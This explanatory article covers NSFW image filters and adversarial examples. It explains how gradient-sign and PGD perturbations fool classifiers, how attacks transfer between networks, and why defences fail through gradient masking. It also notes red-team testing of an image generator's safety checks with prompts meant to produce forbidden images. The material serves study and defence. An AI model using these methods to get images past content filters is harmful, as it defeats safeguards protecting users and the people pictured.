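# Adversarial Examples and NSFW Image Detection: Classifying What a Picture Shows and What It Makes Viewers Feel

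## Image classifiers, NSFW filters and the two questions a label can answer

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of a set of labels, such as "cat", "dog" and "ship". An NSFW detector is a classifier trained to flag sexual images and, in some systems, violent or shocking ones. NSFW stands for "not safe for work". *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) describes it as an internet acronym that marks content as inappropriate, usually because it is sexual, violent or otherwise offensive. Social networks, search engines and the companies behind AI image generators run these detectors on far more pictures than their staff could look at. A filter then hides or blocks images that score too high, or sends them for human review.

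Such filters go wrong in two ways. First, people can build pictures, called adversarial examples, that make a classifier give a confident answer anyone would reject after a second look. Second, engineers train a detector on labels for what a picture shows, while the people who want the picture filtered often care about how it will make viewers feel.

### From pixels to a score

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high therefore contains 1,440,000 numbers. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) point out in their Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* that all the pixels change when the camera moves, even though the cat is the same. There is no obvious way to write rules by hand for which grids of numbers show a cat, so engineers collect images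 that people have labelled, use an algorithm to fit a classifier to them, and test the result on new images.

The simplest version is a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel value by a number called a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, using a separate set of weights for each label. Li and colleagues work through a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, which gives a cat score of −96.8. The weights for "dog" give a much higher score of 437.9. These raw scores are called logits. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with simple non-linear steps in between, and also outputs a list of logits.

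Logits are hard to interpret because they can be negative and have no fixed scale, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Suppose an image of a cat gets a logit of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for a second label and −1.7 for a third. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, then divides each result by their total to get probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier has chosen the wrong label, and a loss function measures how large the error is. Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, −log(0.13), or 2.04. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over ten labels would have a loss of about 2.3. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss across the labelled images.

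Two features of this procedure matter for filters. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier whose only labels are "cat", "dog" and "ship" will divide the total among them even when the picture shows a teapot. A high probability therefore means only that one label scored higher than the others. Training also rewards only agreement with the labels. If the annotators (the people paid or recruited to label the images) answered the question "is there a naked body here?", the classifier learns to predict answers to that question, whatever its owner later uses it for.

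### From a score to a decision

An image classifier outputs a probability, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter hides a picture. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine learning course, illustrates this with a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. Both emails go to the spam folder when the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does when it is raised to 0.95, even though the scores haven't changed.

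An NSFW filter produces a false positive when it flags a harmless image and a false negative when it lets through an image it should have flagged. Raising the threshold for flagging generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm, and that differs between, for example, a children's website and an art museum.

A filter's usefulness also depends on how rare the unwanted images are. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is sexual, and a filter catches every sexual picture but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 pictures, it will flag about 101, of which 100 are harmless. The filter would be a nuisance in use, even though it would score very well on a test set that was half sexual images and half holiday photos.

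Measuring both kinds of error is difficult. Leu and colleagues audited three detectors, two of which flag an image when a score passes 0.7, on collections of photographs that contained nothing unsafe, so every flag was a false positive. They did not calculate a false negative rate because they could not find a reliable, well-labelled collection of NSFW images, and they also had ethical reservations about downloading and keeping such material. They note that a low false positive rate alone does not prove that a detector is good, because one that never flags anything has no false positives.

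### The panda and the gibbon

The best-known picture in this field is of a panda, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then added a faint layer of what looks like coloured static, too weak for a person to notice, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The static itself looked nothing like a gibbon, and GoogLeNet's top label for it alone was "nematode", a kind of worm, with only 8.2% confidence.

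Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the static from the classifier's own weights rather than generating it at random, and the mathematics of their method explains why such a small change can have such a large effect. Researchers call the change that turns an image into an adversarial example a perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues reserved "adversarial example" for ordinary images altered by small, deliberately worst-case perturbations. A broader definition is better for studying filters: an adversarial example is an input made or chosen so that a classifier gives an answer people judge to be wrong. Someone who wants to get a picture past a filter has no particular reason to keep the change invisible, or even to start from an image that the filter handles correctly.

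An adversarial example differs from an ordinary mistake in that someone deliberately looked for it. One of the three detectors that Leu and colleagues audited made ordinary mistakes when it flagged unaltered photographs of sausages and donuts. The detector measures how close an image is to a set of undisclosed NSFW concepts, and the auditors suspect that some of those concepts have shapes similar to these foods. The frequency of such mistakes in normal use depends on how common such images are, but someone who searches for errors will find them far more often than the average error rate suggests.

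GoogLeNet is long obsolete, but the altered panda photograph it misclassified is still the clearest demonstration that a classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs without using the features that people use.

### Where the detectors work

Social networks are the most visible users of NSFW filters. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), posts that broke the rules on adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the fall to its use of large language models in enforcement. The report puts "enforcement precision", the company's measure of over-enforcement, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If precision has its usual meaning, roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. That figure covers all of Meta's policies, so it is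 not the error rate of a nudity detector.

Search engines use detectors to keep explicit pictures out of results, and smaller websites can pay to use one. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* describes a service that checks an image for five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. For each category, it returns one of five grades, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Customers set their own thresholds, and Google Cloud suggests that they use the grades to decide which uploads a person should review.

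One way developers of AI models use detectors is to clean training data. RedCaps, a large collection of images with captions, was filtered with one of the three detectors in the audit. Errors at this stage are hard to spot afterwards. Leu and colleagues found that all three detectors wrongly flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men. They warn that a dataset cleaned this way ends up with fewer women in it, and that a model trained on it may also show fewer women in its output.

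Detectors also check the pictures that image generators produce. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, came with a "safety checker" that replaces a flagged picture with a black rectangle. Newer products add more checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a check on the request before generation starts, followed by a monitoring model that examines any uploaded image and then the finished picture. OpenAI tested these safeguards together, using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. On the sexual prompts, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models, made a harmless picture 10.4% of the time, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% ended in a forbidden image that a user would have seen. An automated grader labeled the results on a fixed set of prompts, and OpenAI cautions that the labels may contain errors.

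### What does it show, and what will a viewer feel?

All these systems attach labels to pictures, and a label can answer more than one question. "What does this show?" is about depicted content: the objects, bodies, acts and setting. "What will a viewer feel?" is about the induced response, which may be disgust, sexual arousal, fear, amusement or nothing much. A label can also describe the intended effect, which is the response the picture's maker or poster meant to produce. The answers often go together, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in the following four cases.

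| Picture | What it shows | What a viewer is likely to feel | What the maker meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a breast examination in a medical textbook | A bare breast and a doctor's hands | Little, or slight discomfort | To teach |
| Nude painting in a museum | A naked body, in paint | Admiration or boredom; for some, embarrassment | Beauty, sometimes desire |
| Clothed model in a sexualised pose | A clothed body | Sexual interest, or unease | To arouse, or to sell something |
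| Red paint spilled on a floor | Paint | Alarm for a moment, then nothing | Often nothing at all |

Commercial labels mix the two questions. In Google Cloud's definitions, "adult" covers nudity, pornography and sexual activity, which mostly concerns what a picture shows. "Racy" also covers visible content, such as skimpy or sheer clothing, but it includes "lewd or provocative poses", and an annotator can hardly call a pose provocative without some idea of whom it would provoke. "Spoof" means that somebody has altered a picture to make it seem funny or offensive, so applying the label involves guessing the intended effect.

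The medical photograph shows why a single label is rarely enough. Google's scheme has a separate label for medical images, so a customer can choose to allow a picture that scores high on both "adult" and "medical". Meta considers why an image was shared. The nudity section of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* makes exceptions for images that people clearly share as part of a protest or for educational or medical reasons. Under such a rule, the same photograph may be acceptable in one post and forbidden in another. A classifier that receives only the pixels cannot tell the two posts apart, however well it is trained.

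People disagree about whether the nude painting is NSFW. Leu and colleagues list bodies in art, statues and classic works among the cases that make any universal definition of NSFW doubtful, and courts, philosophers and annotators have all drawn the line in different places. The clothed pose is different because a filter may let it through by design. One of the audited detectors has separate labels for "porn" and "sexy", and the auditors, following its usual configuration, counted an image as NSFW only when the "porn" score passed the threshold, so a picture that was merely "sexy" got through.

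### Misreading the picture, or measuring the wrong thing

A proxy is something people measure because it is easier to measure than what they care about. School exam results, for example, are a proxy for learning. When a filter is meant to spare viewers distress or embarrassment, what a picture shows is a proxy for how it makes them feel. This is a sensible proxy because two annotators can usually agree on whether a photograph contains a naked body, but they agree much less often on how it makes them feel.

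This gives a filter two ways to fail. The detector may misidentify what the picture shows, for example by classifying red paint as blood or a donut as something sexual. The panda is the same kind of error, except that someone caused it deliberately. Or the detector may correctly identify what the picture shows when that was the wrong thing to measure. It correctly reports a bare breast in the medical photograph and no nudity in the sexualised pose, but anyone who cared about the viewer's response would count the first as a false positive and the second as a false negative.

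Sometimes a filter is meant to protect the person in the picture, regardless of how viewers respond. Meta says it removes sexual imagery by default to keep out pictures of minors and pictures shared without consent. Even here, the depicted content is a proxy, because an image doesn't show whether the person agreed to share it.

The two failures need different fixes, and ordinary testing finds only one of them. Training a classifier on more images of spilled paint, or training it to be harder to fool, may correct a misreading. Neither will help with the medical photograph, because a detector that gets better at finding bare skin will flag it with more confidence. Testers count false positives and false negatives by comparing the detector's output with the annotators' labels, so if the annotators recorded only what each picture shows, a detector could match every label and still flag the medical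 photograph.

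## How a change too small to see can flip a classifier's answer

The static that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon changed each pixel value by roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. One such change has almost no effect on a classifier's score. But a photograph contains many pixel values, and the small effects add up if every change moves the score in the same direction. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the total effect.

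### Adding up 150,528 small changes

Take a linear classifier with a single logit, for "gibbon". Call the pixel values of a picture x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the weights w₁ to wₙ, and the constant b. The logit is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Now someone adds a small amount η₁ to the first pixel value, η₂ to the second, and so on. The logit changes by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Suppose no pixel value may move by more than ε in either direction. The logit rises most if the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, because every product is then positive:

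largest change in z = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Each pixel value can change by at most ε however large the picture is, but the sum gains a term for every extra pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this difference.

Here is the calculation with numbers. Many classifiers take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which is 150,528 values once each pixel has its red, green and blue. The weights in this example are invented: each one is either 0.01 or −0.01. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The logit can then move by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If a photograph of a panda starts with a gibbon logit of −2, it ends at 3.9. With only two possible answers, softmax reduces to 1/(1 + *e*^−z), so the probability of "gibbon" goes from 12% to 98%. (A pixel value already at 0 or 1 can move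 in only one direction, so a real picture would give a slightly smaller shift.)

Random static of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel value goes up or down by 1/255 at random, about half the changes raise the logit and the other half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The logit typically shifts by 0.01 × 1/255 × √150,528, or about 0.015, and the probability stays at 12%. The calculated change shifts the logit 388 times as much, although it moves no pixel value any further. A classifier can therefore work well on grainy photos from a cheap camera and still fail when the static is calculated.

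The largest shift also depends on the picture's size. With weights of the same size and a picture of 112 × 112 pixels, it is about 1.5, which would raise the probability of "gibbon" to only 37%.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits, and the pattern of pluses and minuses looks like neither a 3 nor a 7.

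### From one sum to a deep network

Close to a given picture, a deep network behaves much like a linear classifier with the gradient as its weights, even though the network has no single weight for each pixel value. The gradient is a list with one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Training software already computes gradients to adjust a network's weights, and computing them for the pixels instead takes little extra work.

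This gives the gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the picture, L is the loss on the correct label, ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each number in it with +1 or −1. The method needs one gradient calculation and one addition. In their tests, it made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, it made another network misclassify 87.15% of the images.

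A single step relies on the gradient staying the same between the old picture and the new one, but in a deep network it usually changes along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore took many small steps, recalculated the gradient after each, and cut any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

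Such a search could get stuck on a mediocre perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations, often nearly at right angles to one another, but with almost the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which became a common way to test defences.

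Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared attacks that aim for one particular wrong answer with attacks that accept any wrong answer. On photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, forcing a particular answer required only a modestly larger perturbation, and the difference shrank as the resolution rose.

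### Why hiding the weights is not enough

A perturbation made for one network often fools another, even if the second has a different design and was trained on different pictures. Researchers call this transfer. Calculating a gradient requires access to the network, but an attacker without access to a company's classifier can make the perturbation on another network, so keeping the classifier's weights secret may not protect it.

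A picture made to fool one network may not fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one they had trained to resist their attack. Pictures made to fool the resistant network also fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, less than half the success rate of attacking the ordinary network directly.

Some attacks don't use the gradient. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to produce 1,008 pictures on which pairs of classifiers confidently disagreed. The search needed only the probabilities the classifiers returned.

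Transfer also shows that the cause of adversarial examples must be something separately trained networks have in common. This rules out the most obvious explanation, that a network picks up accidental quirks from its particular training pictures. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on whether adversarial examples can be eliminated, compares such quirks to bugs in hastily written software, which two separately written programs would be unlikely to share.

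### Are networks too close to linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the common factor is linearity. Engineers build deep networks from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train, so the sum in the worked example applies to them too. If this is right, simple linear classifiers should be just as easy to fool, a single gradient step should be enough to fool a deep network, and training on random noise should give hardly any protection because random changes cancel out. All three predictions held up. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random noise still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial digits.

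The linearity explanation works best for very small changes. As Mądry and colleagues allowed larger ones, the perturbations they found aligned less and less with the gradient at the starting picture, and some pointed partly against it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a result that is even harder to reconcile with linearity. A network trained to withstand single-step attacks, with changes of up to 8/255, scored 84.89% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 0% under a stronger set of attacks. If the network were linear, the single step would already be the worst possible change within that limit, so the stronger attacks would not have lowered its score further.

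The worked example assumed that the weights had a large total, but linearity doesn't explain why training on photographs produces such weights.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the cause lies in the photographs, which contain faint patterns that correlate with the label. A network trained only to be accurate will use any pattern that helps, whether it is a tail, a pair of ears or something no person would notice.

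They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is, scaled so that it averages zero. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning that f tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has altered every picture, within the permitted limit, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust. It helps the classifier on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can alter them so that it points to the wrong label.

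To show that such features exist, they picked a random new label for each training picture, perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that label, and saved it under the new label. For example, a photograph of a dog that the classifier now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although anyone looking at it would see a dog. They then trained a fresh network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

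The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, it should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the originals.

In a stricter second version, Ilyas and colleagues replaced each label by a fixed rule, as if every dog became a cat and every cat a ship. The visible content now consistently matched the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would do worse than chance on normal photographs. The networks scored 43.7% and 64.4%, so they must have learned something from the perturbations that also held for ordinary pictures.

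This account explains transfer well, since separately trained networks would find many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with a sixth network. The sixth network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

The hidden-pattern explanation does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues say that adversarial examples may have other causes too, and they cite perturbations made by Preetum Nakkiran that fool a network but give a new one nothing useful to learn. They also acknowledge Gabriel Goh's finding that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version can come from visible features that leak through. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the hidden patterns are useful in general, since the relabelled datasets came from networks trained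 on labels. A pattern that helps only networks trained in the same way may come more from the training method than from dogs and cats themselves.

### Texture and other shortcuts

Classifiers can also rely on patterns that people see but don't consider part of what the label means. If most training photographs of ships include water, water becomes a shortcut for "ship", and fur may become one for "cat". One reader's comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* applies this to adversarial examples, arguing that networks give too much weight to pixel-level detail compared with overall shape, and remain confident even when the two conflict. Faint static changes the detail but not the outline, so a network that relied on shape should be harder to fool.

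The evidence for this is thin. Another commenter replied that the preference for texture disappears in large models and seems specific to convolutional networks, an older design that builds up its answer from small patches of the picture. If the commenter and the theory are both right, newer designs should be harder to fool. But in the seed experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the network built on CLIP, a large model of a newer type called a vision transformer, was the easiest to fool of four undefended networks. This is only a hint against the theory, because nobody measured how much that network relied on texture. Shortcuts better explain ordinary mistakes, such as a classifier missing a ship because it is in dry dock.

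### The geometry of many dimensions

Mathematicians treat a picture with 150,528 values as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions according to the answer it gives, so moving a picture across a region's edge changes the answer. In spaces with this many dimensions, almost every point in a large region can lie very close to its edge. If this is true of pictures, adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier.

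Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examine one theorem of this kind, by Shafahi and colleagues. It states that a picture from a given class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example nearby, with a probability of at least

1 − U × *e*^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

Here n is the number of pixel values, γ is the average squared change to a pixel value, and U measures how tightly the class is packed at its densest point. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the space evenly, U is 10. With a typical change of 1/255, the formula then gives more than 99.9% for a 224 × 224-pixel picture, but a negative and therefore uninformative number for a 32 × 32-pixel picture.

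Real photographs don't fill the space evenly. Almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static, and pictures of pumpkin seeds occupy a tiny part of the rest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much space each class occupies by fitting a box around it, and found that the boxes shrink extremely fast as resolution rises. U is then so large that the formula gives a negative number for realistic perturbations. The theorem remains true, but it gives no useful information about photographs of seeds. This doesn't prove that a robust classifier is possible, because the classes would also have to lie far enough apart.

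Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks on their three collections, with pictures from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and looked for the smallest change that fooled each network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Larger pictures needed less change per pixel, as the linear calculation also predicts. For one network that classified seed photographs after a program had removed noise from them, the typical change fell from about 2.2 steps on the 0–255 scale to about 1.1 as the pictures got larger. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the pictures or the design of the networks.

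In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) mapped the set of pictures that a network classifies as a cat with at least 90% confidence. They repeatedly started from random static and followed the gradient until the network reached that confidence. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and for an ordinary network the set extended in about 3,060 independent directions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class vary in about 10. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every picture, including those of dogs.

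This theory predicts that networks that are harder to fool accept a narrower set. This prediction held across the 18 networks Salvatore and colleagues tested, although the most robust ones still had around 250 directions. The result is only a correlation, because nobody had trained any of these networks to narrow the set. Robust training could still cause both effects separately.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a series of proofs that untrained networks with random weights already have adversarial examples. For some designs, the perturbation's overall size need only be about that of the picture divided by √n, where √n is again 388 for a picture of 150,528 values. These networks have seen no photographs, so predictive patterns in photographs cannot be the whole explanation. But Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment is hard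 to explain by geometry alone. Most likely, summing over many pixel values makes small perturbations powerful in almost any network, while training on photographs determines which perturbations work and explains why networks share them.

### Training on the worst case

The most widely studied defence is to put adversarial examples into the training set with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this adversarial training as a min-max problem:

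minimise over θ: the average, over all pictures x with label y, of the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The symbol θ stands for all the network's weights, and δ is a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than ε. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the outer part is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep even this worst loss low. In practice, the software uses PGD to alter a batch of pictures to fool the current network, adjusts the weights to do better on the altered pictures, and moves to the next batch. It has to compute new attacks every time because the old ones become less effective as the weights change.

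In the linear case, the inner problem has an exact answer, the same ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) as before, so adversarial training pushes that total down. If it shrank every weight in the gibbon example from 0.01 to 0.001, an attacker could move the logit by only 0.59. But a classifier with such small weights can make less use of faint patterns spread across the picture, some of which helped it classify correctly. Ilyas and colleagues argue that robustness tends to reduce accuracy because the training keeps the network from using information that is predictive but easy to tamper with. They also describe artificial problems in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the two goals don't always conflict.

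If the software could solve the inner problem exactly and the loss were low, no permitted perturbation would fool the classifier. PGD is only a search, so it gives no such guarantee for a deep network. Any protection also applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that the MultiRobustBench benchmark tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When testers counted only the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

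Robust networks also need to be large. Mądry and colleagues found that a network big enough to classify ordinary pictures was often too small to resist strong attacks. Among the four robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used, the smallest, with 44.5 million weights, classified 42.2% of pictures correctly under attack, and one with 196.5 million classified 62.3% correctly. Differences in training explain part of that gap.

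### What robustness costs, and where it stands in 2026

Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still gets right under a standard set of attacks designed to change its answer. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. It also lists each robust model's accuracy on ordinary pictures, but not what a model without the defence would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for all 186 models on the leaderboard.

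| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Most robust model: ordinary accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The last column somewhat exaggerates how much accuracy robust models lose, because the best ordinary models often have better designs or more training data. Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, because Bunzel could match every design exactly for that dataset.

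A loss of that size on ordinary pictures could easily outweigh the benefit for a filter that checks millions of harmless pictures and is rarely attacked. Better training recovers a little of the loss. A method in *Generalist++* (2025) raised one ImageNet network's ordinary accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and made the network slightly more robust.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow for such a small problem. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best network had a robust accuracy of 46%, measured with PGD rather than AutoAttack. The record under AutoAttack was about 71% in 2023. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised it to 74% by training on 300 million artificial pictures, and another group reached 75.28% later that year. The newest entry Bunzel found on the leaderboard in July 2026 was from 2024.

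Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far larger networks and more data could take the methods of the time. They predicted that accuracy on altered pictures would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The forecast assumes that training methods stay the same, so better algorithms could change it. The ceiling is partly due to the test itself, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures had changed so much that people no longer gave them the original label either. Robust classifiers also still often disagreed with people about the pictures that Reznik and colleagues generated, so a good score doesn't mean that a network classifies pictures as people do.

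### Why many published defences later failed

The numbers above come from a leaderboard that tests every model the same way. Before such tests became common, researchers often reported much better results that later tests did not confirm. *Auto-ART* describes how the developers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models. For most of them, the original papers had overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

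A common reason is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose the designer of the gibbon classifier rounds every probability to the nearest whole per cent. A tiny change to one pixel value no longer alters the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A program that relies on the gradient stops without finding an adversarial example, and the designer reports that the attack failed. But the weights haven't changed, and the same perturbation still raises the probability from 12% to 98%. An attacker can calculate that perturbation on a copy of the classifier without the rounding, or make it on another network and rely on transfer.

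Masking can arise unintentionally. According to *Auto-ART*, even TRADES, a respected form of adversarial training, shows masking under some training settings.

Other defences failed because their inventors tested them only against weak attacks. The network that scored 0% in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had trained on single-step attacks, and it could have looked successful if tested only against those. Even a test with a fairly strong attack can overstate robustness by a large margin. Another network in the same paper scored 51.31% against a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% against AutoAttack.

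Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper may contain an early sign of the problem. Their resistant network got 17.9% of digits wrong when they attacked it directly, and 19.6% wrong when they used adversarial examples made for the ordinary network. An attack that uses a network's own gradient should normally do at least as well as one made for another network. When it does worse, testers now suspect that the gradient is misleading. The difference is small and could have another cause, but the 17.9% almost certainly understates how easy that network was to fool.

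AutoAttack guards against this by including an attack that uses no gradients. But its four attacks are fixed, and a defence may resist all of them yet fail against one designed specifically to break it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

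## Why people reject the classifier's answer when they look again

Robust accuracy counts an answer as wrong when it differs from the picture's original label. This is a convention, because an altered photograph no longer records a real scene against which the answer could be checked. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) contrast labelling a picture with asking whether a number is prime, which has a correct answer whatever people think. They assumed that a small perturbation does not change what a picture shows, so the label people gave the original still applies. They based this on the judgement of people who could look for as long as they liked.

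This standard is useful only if people with time to look agree with one another, and mostly they do. Reznik and colleagues showed 60 people the pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed. Participants chose between the two classifiers' labels, such as "lion" and "race car", with no time limit. Each participant's choice matched the majority choice of the others 85–87% of the time.

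The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time. The design guaranteed an average near 50%, because any choice between two opposing classifiers agrees with exactly one of them. One classifier could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did. Seventeen other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures give a fairer comparison. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

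People disagree about what some pictures show, and a classifier can hardly be wrong about those. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures generated near the border between two of a network's categories, such as frog and turtle. Human viewers also disagreed about which category these pictures belonged to.

### Labels as evidence about a category

A classifier has access to people's considered judgments only through the labels. In February 2020 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked how far a well-designed classifier could get with labels alone. He imagined himself in the program's place, but warned that doing this often misleads people about how programs work.

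His first example is a classifier trained to recognise dumbbells. When testers looked for the images that most strongly triggered it, they got a mixture of dumbbells and the arms holding them. Presumably almost every dumbbell in the training photographs appeared with a flexed arm, so the classifier would have learned the wrong thing even if every label was correct.

Armstrong's remedy is to treat labelled pictures as evidence of the category somebody had in mind, rather than as its definition. He took the idea from *Inverse Reward Design*, a paper that treats the goal a designer writes down for an AI system as evidence of the goal the designer intended. The program would look for features that could separate dumbbells from everything else, find at least two (metal with knobs on the end, and flexed arms), and score them separately. An ordinary classifier might give a photograph of a bare arm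 a single high "dumbbell" score. This one would report a high score for the arm and a low score for the metal, which is a warning that the answer may be wrong. An unusual pattern of activity inside the network would be another warning.

The program's best next step depends on which answers it can give. If its only labels are "dumbbell" and "spaceship", then "dumbbell" is still the better choice for the bare arm, with a warning attached. If it can answer "don't know", it should. A classifier with many labels can improvise this answer by spreading its probability evenly over all of them. The program could also ask a person whether the metal or the arm matters. Armstrong would let people set how cautious the program is, according to how much harm its errors could do.

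Some of these measures also work against adversarial examples. The program could generate its own adversarial examples and check whether new pictures resemble them, or treat an excessively high score as suspicious. Since an attacker may know about the checks, Armstrong suggests making parts of them random.

But here Armstrong reached a limit. His program can establish at most that the altered panda contains an unusual pattern of small changes. It can't rule out that people see those changes and use "gibbon" to mean a picture with that pattern. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment shows that this is more than a philosophical worry. Networks trained on dogs labelled "cat" went on to recognise real cats, so the hidden patterns were good evidence for the label by the only standard available to those networks. Armstrong's program would need information about people, such as which images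 they regard as basically identical.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a study with 346 participants, tested six attacks that set no fixed limit on how much a picture may change. People noticed the changes made by all six. GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), consistently flagged pictures from four of the attacks as altered, but flagging a picture does not establish what it shows.

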